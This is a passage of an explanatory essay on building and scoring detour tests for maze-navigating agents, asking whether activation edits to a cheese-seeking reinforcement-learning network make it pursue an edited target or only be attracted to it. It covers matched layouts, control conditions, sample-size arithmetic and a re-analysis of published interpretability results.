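If the agent learns during the test, visits to the dead end that gradually get shorter are a sign of such a habit. A network with fixed weights won't show this trend, because any habit it has was learned in training. A tester then needs a layout where the habit leads the wrong way. For example, the pocket could open into a junction with two corridors, with the more familiar one leading to another dead end in full view. An agent that turns back by habit should often take the familiar corridor, whereas one that traces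 the corridors should not. Tolman and Honzik's moved block used the same principle by making the rats' practised second choice useless.

### Stepping downhill on path distance

In the table above, the straight-line distance to the target rises for six steps before it falls, while the path distance falls by one at every step. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring square with the lowest path distance would therefore leave the pocket. It could not get stuck before reaching the target, because every other square from which the target is reachable has a neighbour one step closer by path. An agent that used straight-line distance in the same way could get stuck at a square that is closer to the target than any neighbouring square it can move to.

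Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who described behaviour in terms of forces acting within a person's view of a situation, gave a similar account of detours. He held that the direction "towards" a goal is the direction of the first step on the path the person believes leads there. A child facing a toy behind a bench at first sees the toy as straight ahead. When the child sees the way round, the first step away from the toy becomes a step towards it, and the same attraction that held the child at the bench now draws the child round it. In a 1946 essay, reprinted in *Field Theory in Social Science* and quoted in SKMurphy's *Kurt Lewin on Insight*, Lewin described insight as "a change in the cognitive structure of the situation". In the grid, this change means replacing straight-line distance with path distance. This account describes what is different after the insight but doesn't explain how the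 insight comes about.

In 1938 Hull tried to derive young children's behaviour at barriers from learned habits, whereas Lewin had attributed it to psychological forces. Hull had already argued in 1934 that all the routes an animal knows between two places form a family, ranked roughly by length, with shorter routes preferred. If an obstacle blocks the preferred route, the habit of taking it weakens until the habit of taking a longer one is stronger. This takes several failures, which would help to explain why organisms often repeat the same wrong attempt at an obstacle, a fact Hull had listed as needing explanation in his 1936 presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

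The ranking by length came from what Hull called the goal gradient, the idea that reward strengthens an action more the closer it is to the goal. In one of his calculations, two paths from a junction have lengths of 10 and 38. Each run down the short path strengthens the tendency to take it by 4.28 units, against 0.96 for the long one, so the tendency to take the short path grows faster even if the animal takes it only a quarter as often. An animal that learns this way ends up with something like a path-distance map without ever considering a route as a whole.

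The philosopher Charles Taylor argued instead that training on detour problems makes an animal better at "seeing" the solution, and that the language of stimulus and response cannot properly describe this. If he was right, an animal that had practised on some barriers should find its way round quite different ones, where a stock of particular habits would not help it much.

This suggests a way to detect an agent that relies on a learned map. Suppose an agent has learned the path distances around the plain fence, and the tester then adds the arms that turn the fence into a pocket. On the learned map, the starting square has a distance of 10, the square above it 9, and the one above that 8. The agent steps up once and finds a wall where the 8 used to be. It stops there because the other two open squares next to it both have a distance of 10, which makes its own square a false minimum on the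 outdated map. An agent that recalculates the distances from the current layout would turn left and leave the pocket.

Engineers can compute a landscape without false minima in several ways. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* uses harmonic functions for known surroundings. The value of a harmonic function at each point is the average of the values around it, so no point in open space can be lower than everything near it. *The Bulldozer Technique* (2025) repairs a flawed landscape. It fills in the hollow inside a U-shaped obstacle with a ramp that slopes down from a very high value of 1,000 at the innermost point towards the opening, so a robot that starts inside moves down the ramp and out.

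But an agent that has accurate path distances doesn't necessarily follow them. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots in mazes a description of each goal that listed its exact path distances from many landmarks. If complete, such a description contains everything an agent needs to know about the goal to act optimally. Yet in six of nine comparisons, these agents did not perform detectably better or worse than agents with a learned approximation. In one large maze, scrambling the distances until faraway goals were in roughly the wrong order lowered the success rate by only about five or six percentage points, a drop that could have been due to chance. So finding a path-distance map inside an agent, or giving it one, would not show that the map determines where the agent goes.

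### Is following such a map planning?

In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates its own position, the goal's position and the walls from pictures of a small grid world. It uses these estimates to make a map, then computes the remaining cost to the goal from every position with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. It turns left, turns right or goes forward, whichever would leave the lowest remaining cost, then looks again and recomputes.

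In one of their examples, the start and the goal are in the same row, four squares apart, with two wall squares between them. The agent's first move raises its straight-line distance to the goal from 4 to √17 (about 4.12), but opens a way round with a lower remaining cost. The first step past the fence in the grid above adds the same distance. The agent reaches the goal at step 28.

One could say that the agent is just going downhill, since at each moment it compares a few numbers and takes the lowest, as Khatib's robots did. The numbers needn't be computed. A smell that spreads through a room with a barrier in it is stronger along the open way round, so an animal could make the detour by following the smell, without planning. *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023) classes following an odour gradient as an elementary behaviour,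 along with heading straight for a visible landmark, and distinguishes these behaviours from strategies, which break a journey into subgoals.

Shi and colleagues' system does most of its computation when producing the numbers in the map. Dijkstra's algorithm fills in the map by extending routes through the estimated layout, adding up their costs and keeping those with the lowest totals. The final comparison is simple only because the algorithm has already done the search. The system therefore counts as planning by Bush and colleagues' definition.

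The second argument is convincing for this system because its design is known and it recomputes the map at every step. It doesn't extend to every agent that follows path distance. If the distances come from a smell or from long practice in one layout, the agent has not formed or judged a route. A tester could detect a learned map by closing a distant gap that the agent can see. If the agent hasn't visited the gap since it closed, it would still set off towards it as before. But if a network produces correct path distances for every new picture, it will move exactly as a planner that always takes the shortest route would. No arrangement of walls could then distinguish the two, so a tester would have to look inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with theirs.

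An agent can search and still fail a detour if it misreads the walls or judges its routes by the wrong distance. In the same example from Shi and colleagues, another version of the agent, which used the same search but read the picture differently, never left the starting square in 50 steps. In a separate test, a planner that searched over action sequences and scored them by their distance to the goal succeeded in only 11 of 50 episodes.

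An agent that gets out of the pocket more often than stray moves would allow is not just being pulled straight towards the target, but it may still be using a rule simpler than search. A wall-follower passes the test in the minimum number of steps, and so can an agent with a suitable habit or a learned map of that particular layout.

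## How should a detour test be built and scored?

A detour is usually longer than an easy route and has more turns, and an agent might fail for either reason while still pursuing the target. On a grid, a simple relation shows which of these differences a tester can remove.

Let *M* be the number of columns plus the number of rows between the agent and the target, *n* the number of steps on a shortest open route, and *r* the number of those steps that lead away from the target. Then *n* = *M* + 2*r*. Each step up, down, left or right changes the remaining columns plus rows by one, so the *r* steps away from the target add *r* to the total and the other *n* − *r* steps subtract *n* − *r*. The total has to fall from *M* to zero, so *M* + *r* − (*n* − *r*) = 0.

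For the fence in the previous section, *M* is 4 and *r* is 3, so *n* is 10. The pocket raises *r* to 6 and *n* to 16. Each step away adds two steps to the route: the step itself and a later one to make up for it. A tester therefore cannot vary *r* while holding both the start distance and the route length fixed.

### Matched layouts

A detour test should compare each detour with two direct layouts, one with the same starting distance from the target and one with the same route length. If the agent succeeds on both but fails the detour, neither starting distance nor route length alone explains the failure.

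Published results often don't separate the effect of a detour from the effect of a longer route. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a full written description of a grid world and asked for a complete sequence of actions to reach an object. Success fell sharply as the required detour (roughly *n* − *M*, or 2*r*) grew, and it also fell as the solution got longer. A bigger detour from the same distance always makes the route longer, so a test would have to vary the detour at a fixed route length to show which of the two matters.

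Five layouts make a reasonable basic set. In all but the second, the target is six squares to the agent's right.

| Layout | Shortest route | *M* | *n* | *r* | Greatest straight-line distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, same start distance | right 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Direct, same route length | right 5, up 4, right 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Early retreat | up 4, right 6, down 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 7.2 |
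| Late retreat | right 4, up 4, right 2, down 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Two shallow retreats | up 2, right 3, down 4, right 3, up 2 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 6.3 |

The last three have the same *M*, *n* and *r*, so differences between them must come from how the retreat is arranged. In the late-retreat layout, the agent gets within two squares of the target and then must back off to about 4.5. It is never farther away than at the start, so the required retreat is zero, but an agent under attraction would still get stuck two squares from the target. Comparing this layout with the early retreat shows whether closeness makes a detour harder, as it did for Köhler's dog at the wire fence.

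An agent that depends on stray moves should do much better in the layout with two shallow retreats than in the deeper early-retreat layout, so comparing the two helps to detect such moves. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead could show the same pattern.

The three layouts differ slightly in their number of turns, so a tester can add turns to the direct layouts to check whether turns alone make a layout harder. The tester should also run every layout in mirror image, so that a habit of turning left is not mistaken for skill.

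### Why the agent needs a choice

An early-retreat layout that is only a corridor is a poor test because the agent can only go forward, go back or stay still. An agent that keeps moving along corridors will reach the target even if the target has no influence on its route.

To fix this, the tester can put a junction at the start, where one branch leads closer to the target but is a dead end, and the other leads away at first but reaches it. In the early-retreat layout, the tester can make the dead end by opening three squares to the agent's right. An agent that is only attracted to the target walks into the dead end and stays there, while an agent that pursues the target should go up.

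Animal experimenters have used junctions in a similar way. Kabadayi and colleagues describe octopuses that saw food behind a barrier, entered an opaque corridor, and had to choose between two openings at the far end. Only one opening led to the food, and they chose it in about three trials out of four. Random choice would have been right half the time, which gives a clear baseline that a count of arrivals in a corridor with no junction would lack.

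At the maze network's junctions, which Mini and colleagues called decision squares, one branch led to the cheese and another to the top-right corner. In a detour test, the branches differ in how they relate to a single target, so the agent's choice gives evidence about its route as well as its destination.

The corner can still confound the test, because the early retreat goes up and then right, which is also the way to the corner where the maze network tends to go. A network unaffected by the edit could therefore take the correct branch. Pointing the blind alley at the corner instead would bias the test the other way, because the agent might enter the alley on its way to the corner and appear attracted to the edited target.

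A junction with three exits distinguishes these possibilities. The tester rotates the layout so that the target is six squares to the left, the dead end also leads left, and the true route starts downward. A third branch leads right, to the corner. An agent that is merely attracted to the target should go left, one pursuing the edited target should go down, and one still pursuing its old goal should go right.

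It helps to run scripted agents through the same layouts before testing the network, because if a scripted wall-follower passes a layout, the network's success there cannot rule out wall-following. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) supplies a random agent for estimating chance performance and a simple rule-based agent that heads for food and veers forward-left or forward-right when it gets stuck. On a large set of tests based on animal experiments, the rule-based agent would have come 27th out of 64 in an earlier competition, and the modern learning system Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th. These overall ranks include many tests without detours, but they show that a simple script can rank close to a modern learning system.

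### The comparisons to run

A tester needs at least four comparisons for each edited run.

The most important control is the real-target control, in which the tester leaves the network unedited and puts an actual target at the edited place, with the walls unchanged. This shows whether the agent can solve the layout with its ordinary goal. Mini and colleagues made a similar comparison by moving the cheese around the maze, and found that this steered the network better than any of their edits. An edit should therefore be judged against the real target's results in the same layout, since even a real target may not produce perfect success.

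A sham edit is the same size as the real one but made where it should not move the target. A tester can use it to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have changed the route. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations that track the cheese with activations from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%. The 11% estimates how often the replacement alters a choice for reasons unrelated to the cheese's location, so a tester who saw only the 40% would overestimate the effect of moving the cheese.

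Sham edits can also be random. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. They corrected its internal record of the taxi's position and compared the effect with that of equally large edits in random directions. Random edits are easy to make, but they may produce activations that the network never computes by itself. Values taken from another of the network's runs avoid this problem, so they are the better sham when the real edit also uses such values.

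The tester should also run the layout with no edit and no target. If the agent still takes the true route, perhaps because it has learned to avoid visible dead ends, then reaching the target with the edit is not evidence that it has a new goal.

The remaining comparison keeps the edit but removes the barrier, so the blind alley leads straight to the target. This shows whether the edit can bring the agent to the target at all. It also detects an agent that always takes the branch leading away, because that branch is now the wrong one. An agent that follows the open route should change its choice when the tester opens or closes the end of the alley.

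### How long to hold the edit

The tester should decide before the run how long the edit will last, and apply it in the same way whatever the agent does. The maze network has no memory, so the edit has to last for the whole run. If the tester removed the edit halfway through a retreat and the agent turned round, the turn would not show whether the agent had been pursuing the target.

A tester who holds the edit throughout a run supplies the target again at every step. Success therefore shows that the network can find its way to a target it is given, but not that it would remember one. If the agent has memory, the tester can add a second set of runs in which the edit stops at the junction. If the agent still completes the detour, the edit has probably changed something the agent carries forward from step to step.

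It also matters whether the edit specifies a destination or only a direction of travel. The taxi network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal record of the direction to the destination that makes moves in that direction more likely. When they fixed the compass on a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi followed it with a median deviation of about 18 degrees. But the direction to a fixed place changes as an agent goes round a barrier. A compass fixed on east would still point east after the agent had passed the target, so it doesn't specify a destination.

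The test is still fair if the tester updates the compass at every step to point straight at the target, because an agent needs more than the straight-line direction to get round a wall. But if the tester points the compass along the open route, the tester has done the route-finding for the agent. Khatib wanted a higher level of control to do this for his robots by choosing their intermediate goals.

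### How often agents fail with a real target

The real-target control is essential because trained agents often fail detours even when the target is one they were trained to seek. The largest set of results comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition that ran submitted agents on unseen tests modelled on animal experiments. The agents collected food in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The ten best teams averaged 100% on simple tests of going to visible food, but only 12% on the 36 detour tests, where the best score was 12 out of 36. On nine tests with transparent or opaque cylinders, the top ten averaged 48%.

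An edited version of one of these agents could fail most detours for reasons unrelated to the edit. The tests were solvable, though. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 30 of the agents with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of the competition's tasks. The children did significantly better on the level with fixed obstacles, which included detours and ramps, and at least six of them solved every task. They had twice as long as the agents and could learn from one task to the next, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

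In the same study, the competition's winner, an agent called Trrrrr, did well when it started outside a Y-shaped fence with the food inside, but very poorly when the agent and the food changed places. The pet dogs at the V-shaped fence, by contrast, had found it easier to get out than in. A single pair of tasks can't explain the agent's difficulty, but the result is a good reason to run the real-target control in exactly the same layout as the edit, including the starting position.

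Special training helps, though not reliably in new layouts. Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, trained agents on X-shaped mazes with transparent walls, where the agent starts in one quadrant and the food is in another. Their best method solved 93.6% of the training mazes but only 46.2% of the competition tests they tried, some of which had opaque or half-height walls that were new to the agents. The 46.2% is not directly comparable with the competition's 12%, because three of the eight arenas they used belong to an easier introductory category, in which the top ten teams had averaged 53%.

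Early language-model agents also did badly in this arena. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all three had low success on the fixed-obstacle level. The models steered by writing short scripts, at most 30 per run, and often narrowly missed the food, so poor control of movement may explain some of the failures. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o reached the lower end of the children's range on this level, but each model had only 12 trials there.

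Malek and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by describing the whole grid in words. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer systems have since overtaken. Opus 4.6 correctly predicted where a given sequence of actions would lead in 92% of cases, yet the four strongest models each had a solution length beyond which their success at planning in a single attempt collapsed. One possible reason, seen in the written working of the two Claude models, is that they planned by proposing L-shaped corridors, which run along one direction and then the other. No step of an L-shaped route to the target leads away from it, so such a route can't solve a detour without changes. Tests of language models should include a similar prediction task, because a model may fail a detour only because it misunderstands the movement rules.

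Real robots show both outcomes. *GemNav* (2026) tested robot controllers on a course where the robot had to leave the direct line to its goal to get round obstacles. Its own controller, also called GemNav, reached the goal in all five trials, finishing about 0.4 metres from it. Another controller, OmniVLA, turned towards the goal, failed to get round the obstacles and never came closer than about 5 metres. OmniVLA's behaviour looks much like attraction, even though the goal was real and nobody had edited the network.

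Beckmann and colleagues tested another kind of detour by forcing the taxi, on three moves out of four, to take the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. That move almost always led away from the destination. They stopped forcing moves when the taxi had just enough moves left to get there. The network then finished at the destination in 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. The forced moves took the taxi into situations that were rare in training, where the network's record of its own position weakened. A long retreat could similarly confuse an edited agent that still has the right target. Because the experimenters made the retreating moves themselves, this method tests whether an agent can recover after a detour but not whether it will begin one, so walls are better for separating attraction from pursuit.

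### What to record

The tester should record the agent's position at every step and calculate four scores from these positions. The agent's choice at the junction is the first branch it follows for at least two squares, so that a single stray move doesn't decide the score. The tester can note any later change of branch separately.

An agent arrives if it reaches the target square within a time limit, which could be four times the length of the shortest route. For a 14-step route, the limit would be 56 steps. That gives an agent time to explore the blind alley and recover, but an agent strongly pulled towards the target would be unlikely to escape the alley by stray moves in that time. A real target usually ends the run on contact, whereas an edited target may be an empty square that the agent passes through. The tester should count first contact as arrival in both cases, and record separately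 whether the edited agent stays there.

Time against the barrier is the share of steps the agent spends at the closed end of the alley or trying to walk into the wall. It distinguishes an agent that visits the alley briefly from one that stays until time runs out, although both made the wrong choice at the junction.

The last score is where the agent stops, or where it spends most of the final quarter of the run if it keeps moving. Path distance is a better guide here than straight-line distance. At the end of the three-square alley, the agent's straight-line distance to the target has fallen from 6 to 3, but its path distance has risen from 14 to 17. A score based on straight-line distance would count this as progress.

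These results are easiest to interpret together. In the table below, "arrives" means that the agent reliably reaches the target across layouts of that kind.

| Real target, with barrier | Edit, no barrier | Edit, with barrier | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Arrives | Arrives, but not after a sham edit or no edit | Pursuit of the edited target, with or without planning |
| Arrives | Arrives | Stays in the blind alley | Attraction, or closeness overriding a route the agent could follow |
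| Arrives | Arrives | Goes to the place it already favoured | The edit has added a pull but has probably left the old goal in place |
| Arrives | Arrives | Arrives, and also does so after a sham edit or no edit | The layout or the disturbance may explain the arrival |
| Arrives | Arrives | Passes shallow retreats but not deep ones | Stray moves, or route-finding that covers only a few steps |
| Arrives | Does not arrive | Does not arrive | The edit does not work for this place, so the detour says little |
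| Does not arrive | Either result | Does not arrive | Uninformative, because the agent may be unable to solve the layout |

If the agent stays in the blind alley, the tester can move the edited target farther beyond the barrier. If the agent then gets round the barrier, the target's closeness was probably the problem, which resembles the failure of inhibition in animals. If it still stalls, it is more likely to be drawn to the target without planning.

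The agent may also succeed in only some of the real-target control runs, such as 60%. The tester can then compare success rates with the edited and real targets, or use only layouts that the agent solves with a real target. If the tester selects layouts this way, the agent should solve them again in fresh control runs. Otherwise the selection will include some layouts that the agent solved by luck, and the edit will look less effective than it is.

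### How many layouts are enough?

Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of layouts with a real target, and the tester wants to be able to detect a drop to 50% with the edit. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The average of the two success rates is 0.65, and the difference is 0.3, so the number of layouts needed in each condition is:

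*N* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 38.4

The tester therefore needs 39 layouts with a real target and 39 with the edit. Ten of each would be far too few, because if the agent succeeded in eight layouts with a real target and five with the edit, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so it requires 39 different layouts rather than 39 runs in one layout. A network that always takes its most likely action would repeat the same run every time, giving only one observation. Both conditions can use the same 39 layouts. This usually makes the comparison more sensitive if the analysis pairs the results by layout, because a layout that is hard with a real target is likely to be hard with the edit too.

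## Would the edits to maze-solving networks pass?

A program generates the maze network's mazes at random, so thirty-nine different layouts are easy to get. Mini and colleagues ran their edit in 100 mazes and made every open square the target in turn, so their data already contain many detours. But their score averages over each route, so it doesn't show how the agent did at the turns that matter.

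### What the network had learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. They first put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze, and the agent learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. They then trained more networks with the cheese placed randomly within larger regions around that corner. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5-by-5-square region.

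The agent always starts at the bottom left, so every trip in training ran from there to the top right. Routes through the mazes often lead away from the cheese for a while, so the network must have learned to make some detours, but only on the way to that one corner. It is less reliable when the cheese is elsewhere. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Some of the failures in a detour test would therefore probably happen with real cheese too.

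### One activation out of 32,768

The edited layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that forms a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with positive values at the position of the cheese, and these values moved when the cheese did. The +5.5 edit changes one activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, and its strength was chosen using trials on one maze. A fuller edit sets the activation at the same grid position to +1.0 in all eleven channels.

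Neither edit changes the other 117 channels, so both mostly preserve any information the layer contains about the walls. The later layers could use that information to compute a route to the edited target, if they compute routes at all.

The map is too coarse for some detour layouts, though. The mazes are up to 25 squares across and the grid is 16 activations across, so each activation covers an area about a square and a half wide and high. If a tester put the edited target directly behind a wall one square thick, the edit might mark the near side of the wall almost as much as the far side, and an agent that stopped in front of the wall might already be at its target. Moving the target a few squares farther behind the wall avoids this.

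Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and scored how readily the edited network would follow the route to each target. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. The score was higher still with real cheese on the target square, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside those eleven channels.

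The score fell as the target got farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner, which the agent tended to take anyway. Editing seven of the channels still raised the score at every distance, compared with the unedited network. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of Mini and colleagues guessed offhand that the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and about 14% for those in the bottom right.

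Transplanting activations gave similar results. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the cheese channels with those from another maze, where the cheese was in the bottom-right corner. In most of these cases the agent still went to the top right.

### What the score leaves out

The score is called the normalized path probability. Suppose the shortest route to a target has *n* steps, and the network gives the correct moves along it the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *pₙ*. The score is

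(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

The product inside the brackets is the chance that the agent reaches the target without a pause or a wrong move. Taking the *n*th root makes long and short routes comparable, since an agent that gives every correct move a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 whatever the distance. The result is a geometric mean, which can stay high even if one correct move has a very low probability.

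On a 20-step route, the network might give 19 of the correct moves a probability of 0.98 and the remaining one, a turn away from the target, only 0.02. The agent would then complete the route directly about 1.4% of the time (0.98¹⁹ × 0.02). The score would be the twentieth root of that probability, about 0.81, well above the average for either edit.

Another agent might give every correct move a probability of 0.81 and stand still the rest of the time. It has the same score and the same 1.4% chance of a perfect run as the agent with one bad turn, but it always reaches the target, in about 25 steps on average. The agent with one bad turn may well spend the whole run in a dead end. Averages like 0.647 and 0.695 could therefore come from an agent that gets through detours slowly or from one that fails nearly all of them.

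### Sorting the targets

A re-analysis could separate these cases without any new training. Because the mazes have no loops, the agent can't avoid a retreat if the route to a target includes one. The relation *n* = *M* + 2*r* gives the number of steps away from the length of the route and the positions of its two ends. These three targets, from three different mazes, all lie 16 steps from the start:

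| Route from the bottom-left start | *M* | *n* | *r* | Required retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up 8, right 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| up 4, right 8, down 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 0.9 |
| right 6, up 4, left 6 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 3.2 |

An agent under attraction could reach the first target but not the other two. In the published averages all three count alike.

The tester could start by plotting the score against *r*, but would learn more from junctions where the correct exit leads away from the target and another exit leads nearer to it. At each one, the tester would record the probability of the correct exit with the edit, with real cheese on the target square, and with neither. If the edit adds only attraction, the probability with the edit should fall short of the probability with real cheese by much more at these junctions than at ordinary ones. If the edit produces pursuit, the gap should be about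 the same at both.

The cleanest cases are again crossings where the correct exit, the tempting exit and the way to the top-right corner are all different. These are much less common than simple forks, but it is easy to generate more mazes to find them.

The tester can also replace the score with the probability that the agent reaches the target within a set number of steps, such as four times the length of the route. The maze network has no memory, so with a fixed edit its action probabilities depend only on the agent's square. A 13-by-13 maze of this type has 97 open squares. Running the edited network once with the agent on each of them gives every probability that could affect its path, and matrix multiplication then gives the exact chance of reaching the target. Mini and colleagues already computed such probabilities for each square to draw arrows showing where the agent would go. A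 commenter on their post proposed a related calculation that would measure how much an edit matters by where the agent spends its time in the long run.

This would use the dead ends as well as the route, and would show whether an agent that takes the wrong exit comes back. The 96 possible targets in a maze would not be 96 independent trials, because many of them share the same junctions, so the sample size should be the number of mazes.

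### What the unedited network suggests

The unedited network's choices give some idea of how the re-analysis might come out. Both path distance and straight-line distance help to predict whether the network goes for the cheese, but the evidence for path distance is stronger. The two are closely correlated in these mazes (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate with statistics alone. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes using both distances and the distance from the cheese to the corner. Accuracy fell to 81.9% without path distance and to 81.7% without straight-line distance.

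In all 13 networks from the same family, trained with cheese placed in regions of different sizes, a longer path to the cheese made the agent less likely to go for it. A greater straight-line distance made the agent less likely to go for the cheese in nine networks, had no effect in three, and made it more likely in one. In a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the network was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was longer. A network that only headed straight towards cheese would not have responded to the longer path.

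Even so, this shows what affects the agent's choice to go for the cheese. An agent could be sensitive to a route's length but unable to follow every such route to an edited target.

A different researcher came closer to the question by studying how the same network turns the picture into a direction. The researcher made two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese began upwards in one and to the right in the other, and compared the activations in the last convolutional layer, just before the final layers that choose the action. Across rotated copies of the two mazes, the activations in channel 121 added up to 35 or more when the path to the cheese led up, and to about 10 or less when it led in any other direction. Other channels corresponded to right, left and down.

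Since only a wall changed and the cheese did not move, channel 121 was tracking the first step of a route rather than the straight-line direction to the cheese. An agent needs that information to take a detour, and the network computes it after the layer that Mini and colleagues edited.

But the route was often wrong. When the total for channel 121 was above 30 and the cheese was in the training region, the way to the cheese was almost always up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually led to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. The researcher set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% without the change, so the channel does push the agent up, and this is mostly harmful in these mazes.

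That 40% also changes how we should interpret the failed transplants. If the unedited network reaches real cheese in the bottom right less than half the time, an edit that fails there may be working about as well as we could expect. Under the real-target control, many bottom-right targets would be uninformative.

Channel 121 also allows a quick test that takes one pass through the network per picture. The tester puts the agent at the start of a retreat, marks a target with channel 55, and reads the direction channels. If the agent should go up to reach a target on its right, attraction predicts high values in the channel for right, while pursuit predicts high values in channel 121. The tester should also rotate the layout, because the network habitually goes up. To pass, the agent still has to walk the route.

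Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network from this family on hand-drawn layouts. In one, the agent could go up, as it often does, or left, which was a step closer to the goal along the open route. It went left with 96% probability. In another, the agent was in the top-right corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left, but the probability of going left was under 10%. Each result comes from a single layout, but together they are a reason not to assume that this kind of network will go to real cheese whenever the path is easy.

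How far the agent will go out of its way for cheese seems to depend heavily on how close the cheese is to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the agent goes four squares out of its way and another in which it won't go two squares. The cheese in the second maze is nearer to the agent's path by either measure of distance, but farther from the top right corner.

The edit to channel 55 would probably pass the test on some detours to targets near the top-right path, since the network finds routes there and the edit uses the same channels as real cheese. It would probably fail on many detours to the bottom right, often for reasons that have little to do with the edit. For targets in between, the published figures are inconclusive, and attraction remains a possible explanation because of the straight-line effect.

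### Taking the cheese away

Mini and colleagues also edited the network by subtraction. They recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese in place, subtracted those recorded without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the agent mostly ignore the cheese and go towards the top right. Adding it had no noticeable effect.

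The subtraction removes a destination without setting a new one, and the agent falls back on one it already had, the corner. A detour on the way there would therefore test only what the network learned in training. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, as expected if the edit hides cheese in one part of the image. Random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the result was not just the effect of a large disturbance.

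A commenter suggested that the same trick could show where planning begins in the network. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would work, and subtracting it in later layers should also work as long as those layers are only decoding the picture. The layer where this stops working might be where the network begins to plan its moves. But it might only be where the network combines the cheese with other information, so a failure there would need checking by other means.

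The team made a top-right vector in a similar way, using a maze altered to have a path to the extreme top right and the same maze without that path. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. This edit does have a target, but the agent was usually going there anyway. In some mazes, the agent reaches the corner with the vector but stops well short without it. A detour between its usual stopping place and the corner would be a fair test, though success would still show only that the edit strengthened an existing goal.

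### Belief or motive?

Another commenter on the Mini and colleagues post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation. The channel could instead encode a belief about the cheese's location, which one would expect to change when someone moves the cheese. On this view, the edit gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is but doesn't change what the agent wants.

One of the team replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is can be part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation, by which they meant a part of the network's computation that "locally attracts the agent to a target portion of the maze". They added that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, which would mean that each does more than record the cheese's position. The commenter worried that if an agent is clever enough to make complicated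 plans, someone who edits its beliefs may be unable to predict what it will do with them. The team member agreed that this kind of retargeting was unlikely to be practical for very advanced AI, and was more interested in what it could teach people about how networks come to have goals.

Taking a detour doesn't show whether the edit changed what the agent believes or what it wants. An agent that wants cheese and wrongly believes there is some behind a wall will go round the wall, and so will an agent that has stopped caring about cheese and wants to be behind the wall. If the agent stalls instead, the edit may have produced a weak belief, a weak motive, or a tendency to move towards the target without planning a route.

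To tell a changed belief from a changed want, the tester needs something that the agent doesn't want. Suppose a network had learned to avoid a cat, and the editor changed its internal record of the cat's position to an empty square. The agent should avoid that square if the record is a belief, but approach it if marking a square is enough to make the agent want to go there. The tester can't run this test on the maze network because its mazes contain nothing to avoid. With the delivery robot, the difference would show up when the robot's wants changed. A false belief about where the charging point is would stop drawing the robot there once its battery was full.

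### An agent that collects keys

In 2026 another researcher extended this work to an agent with several targets. The agent had mastered Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of 15.

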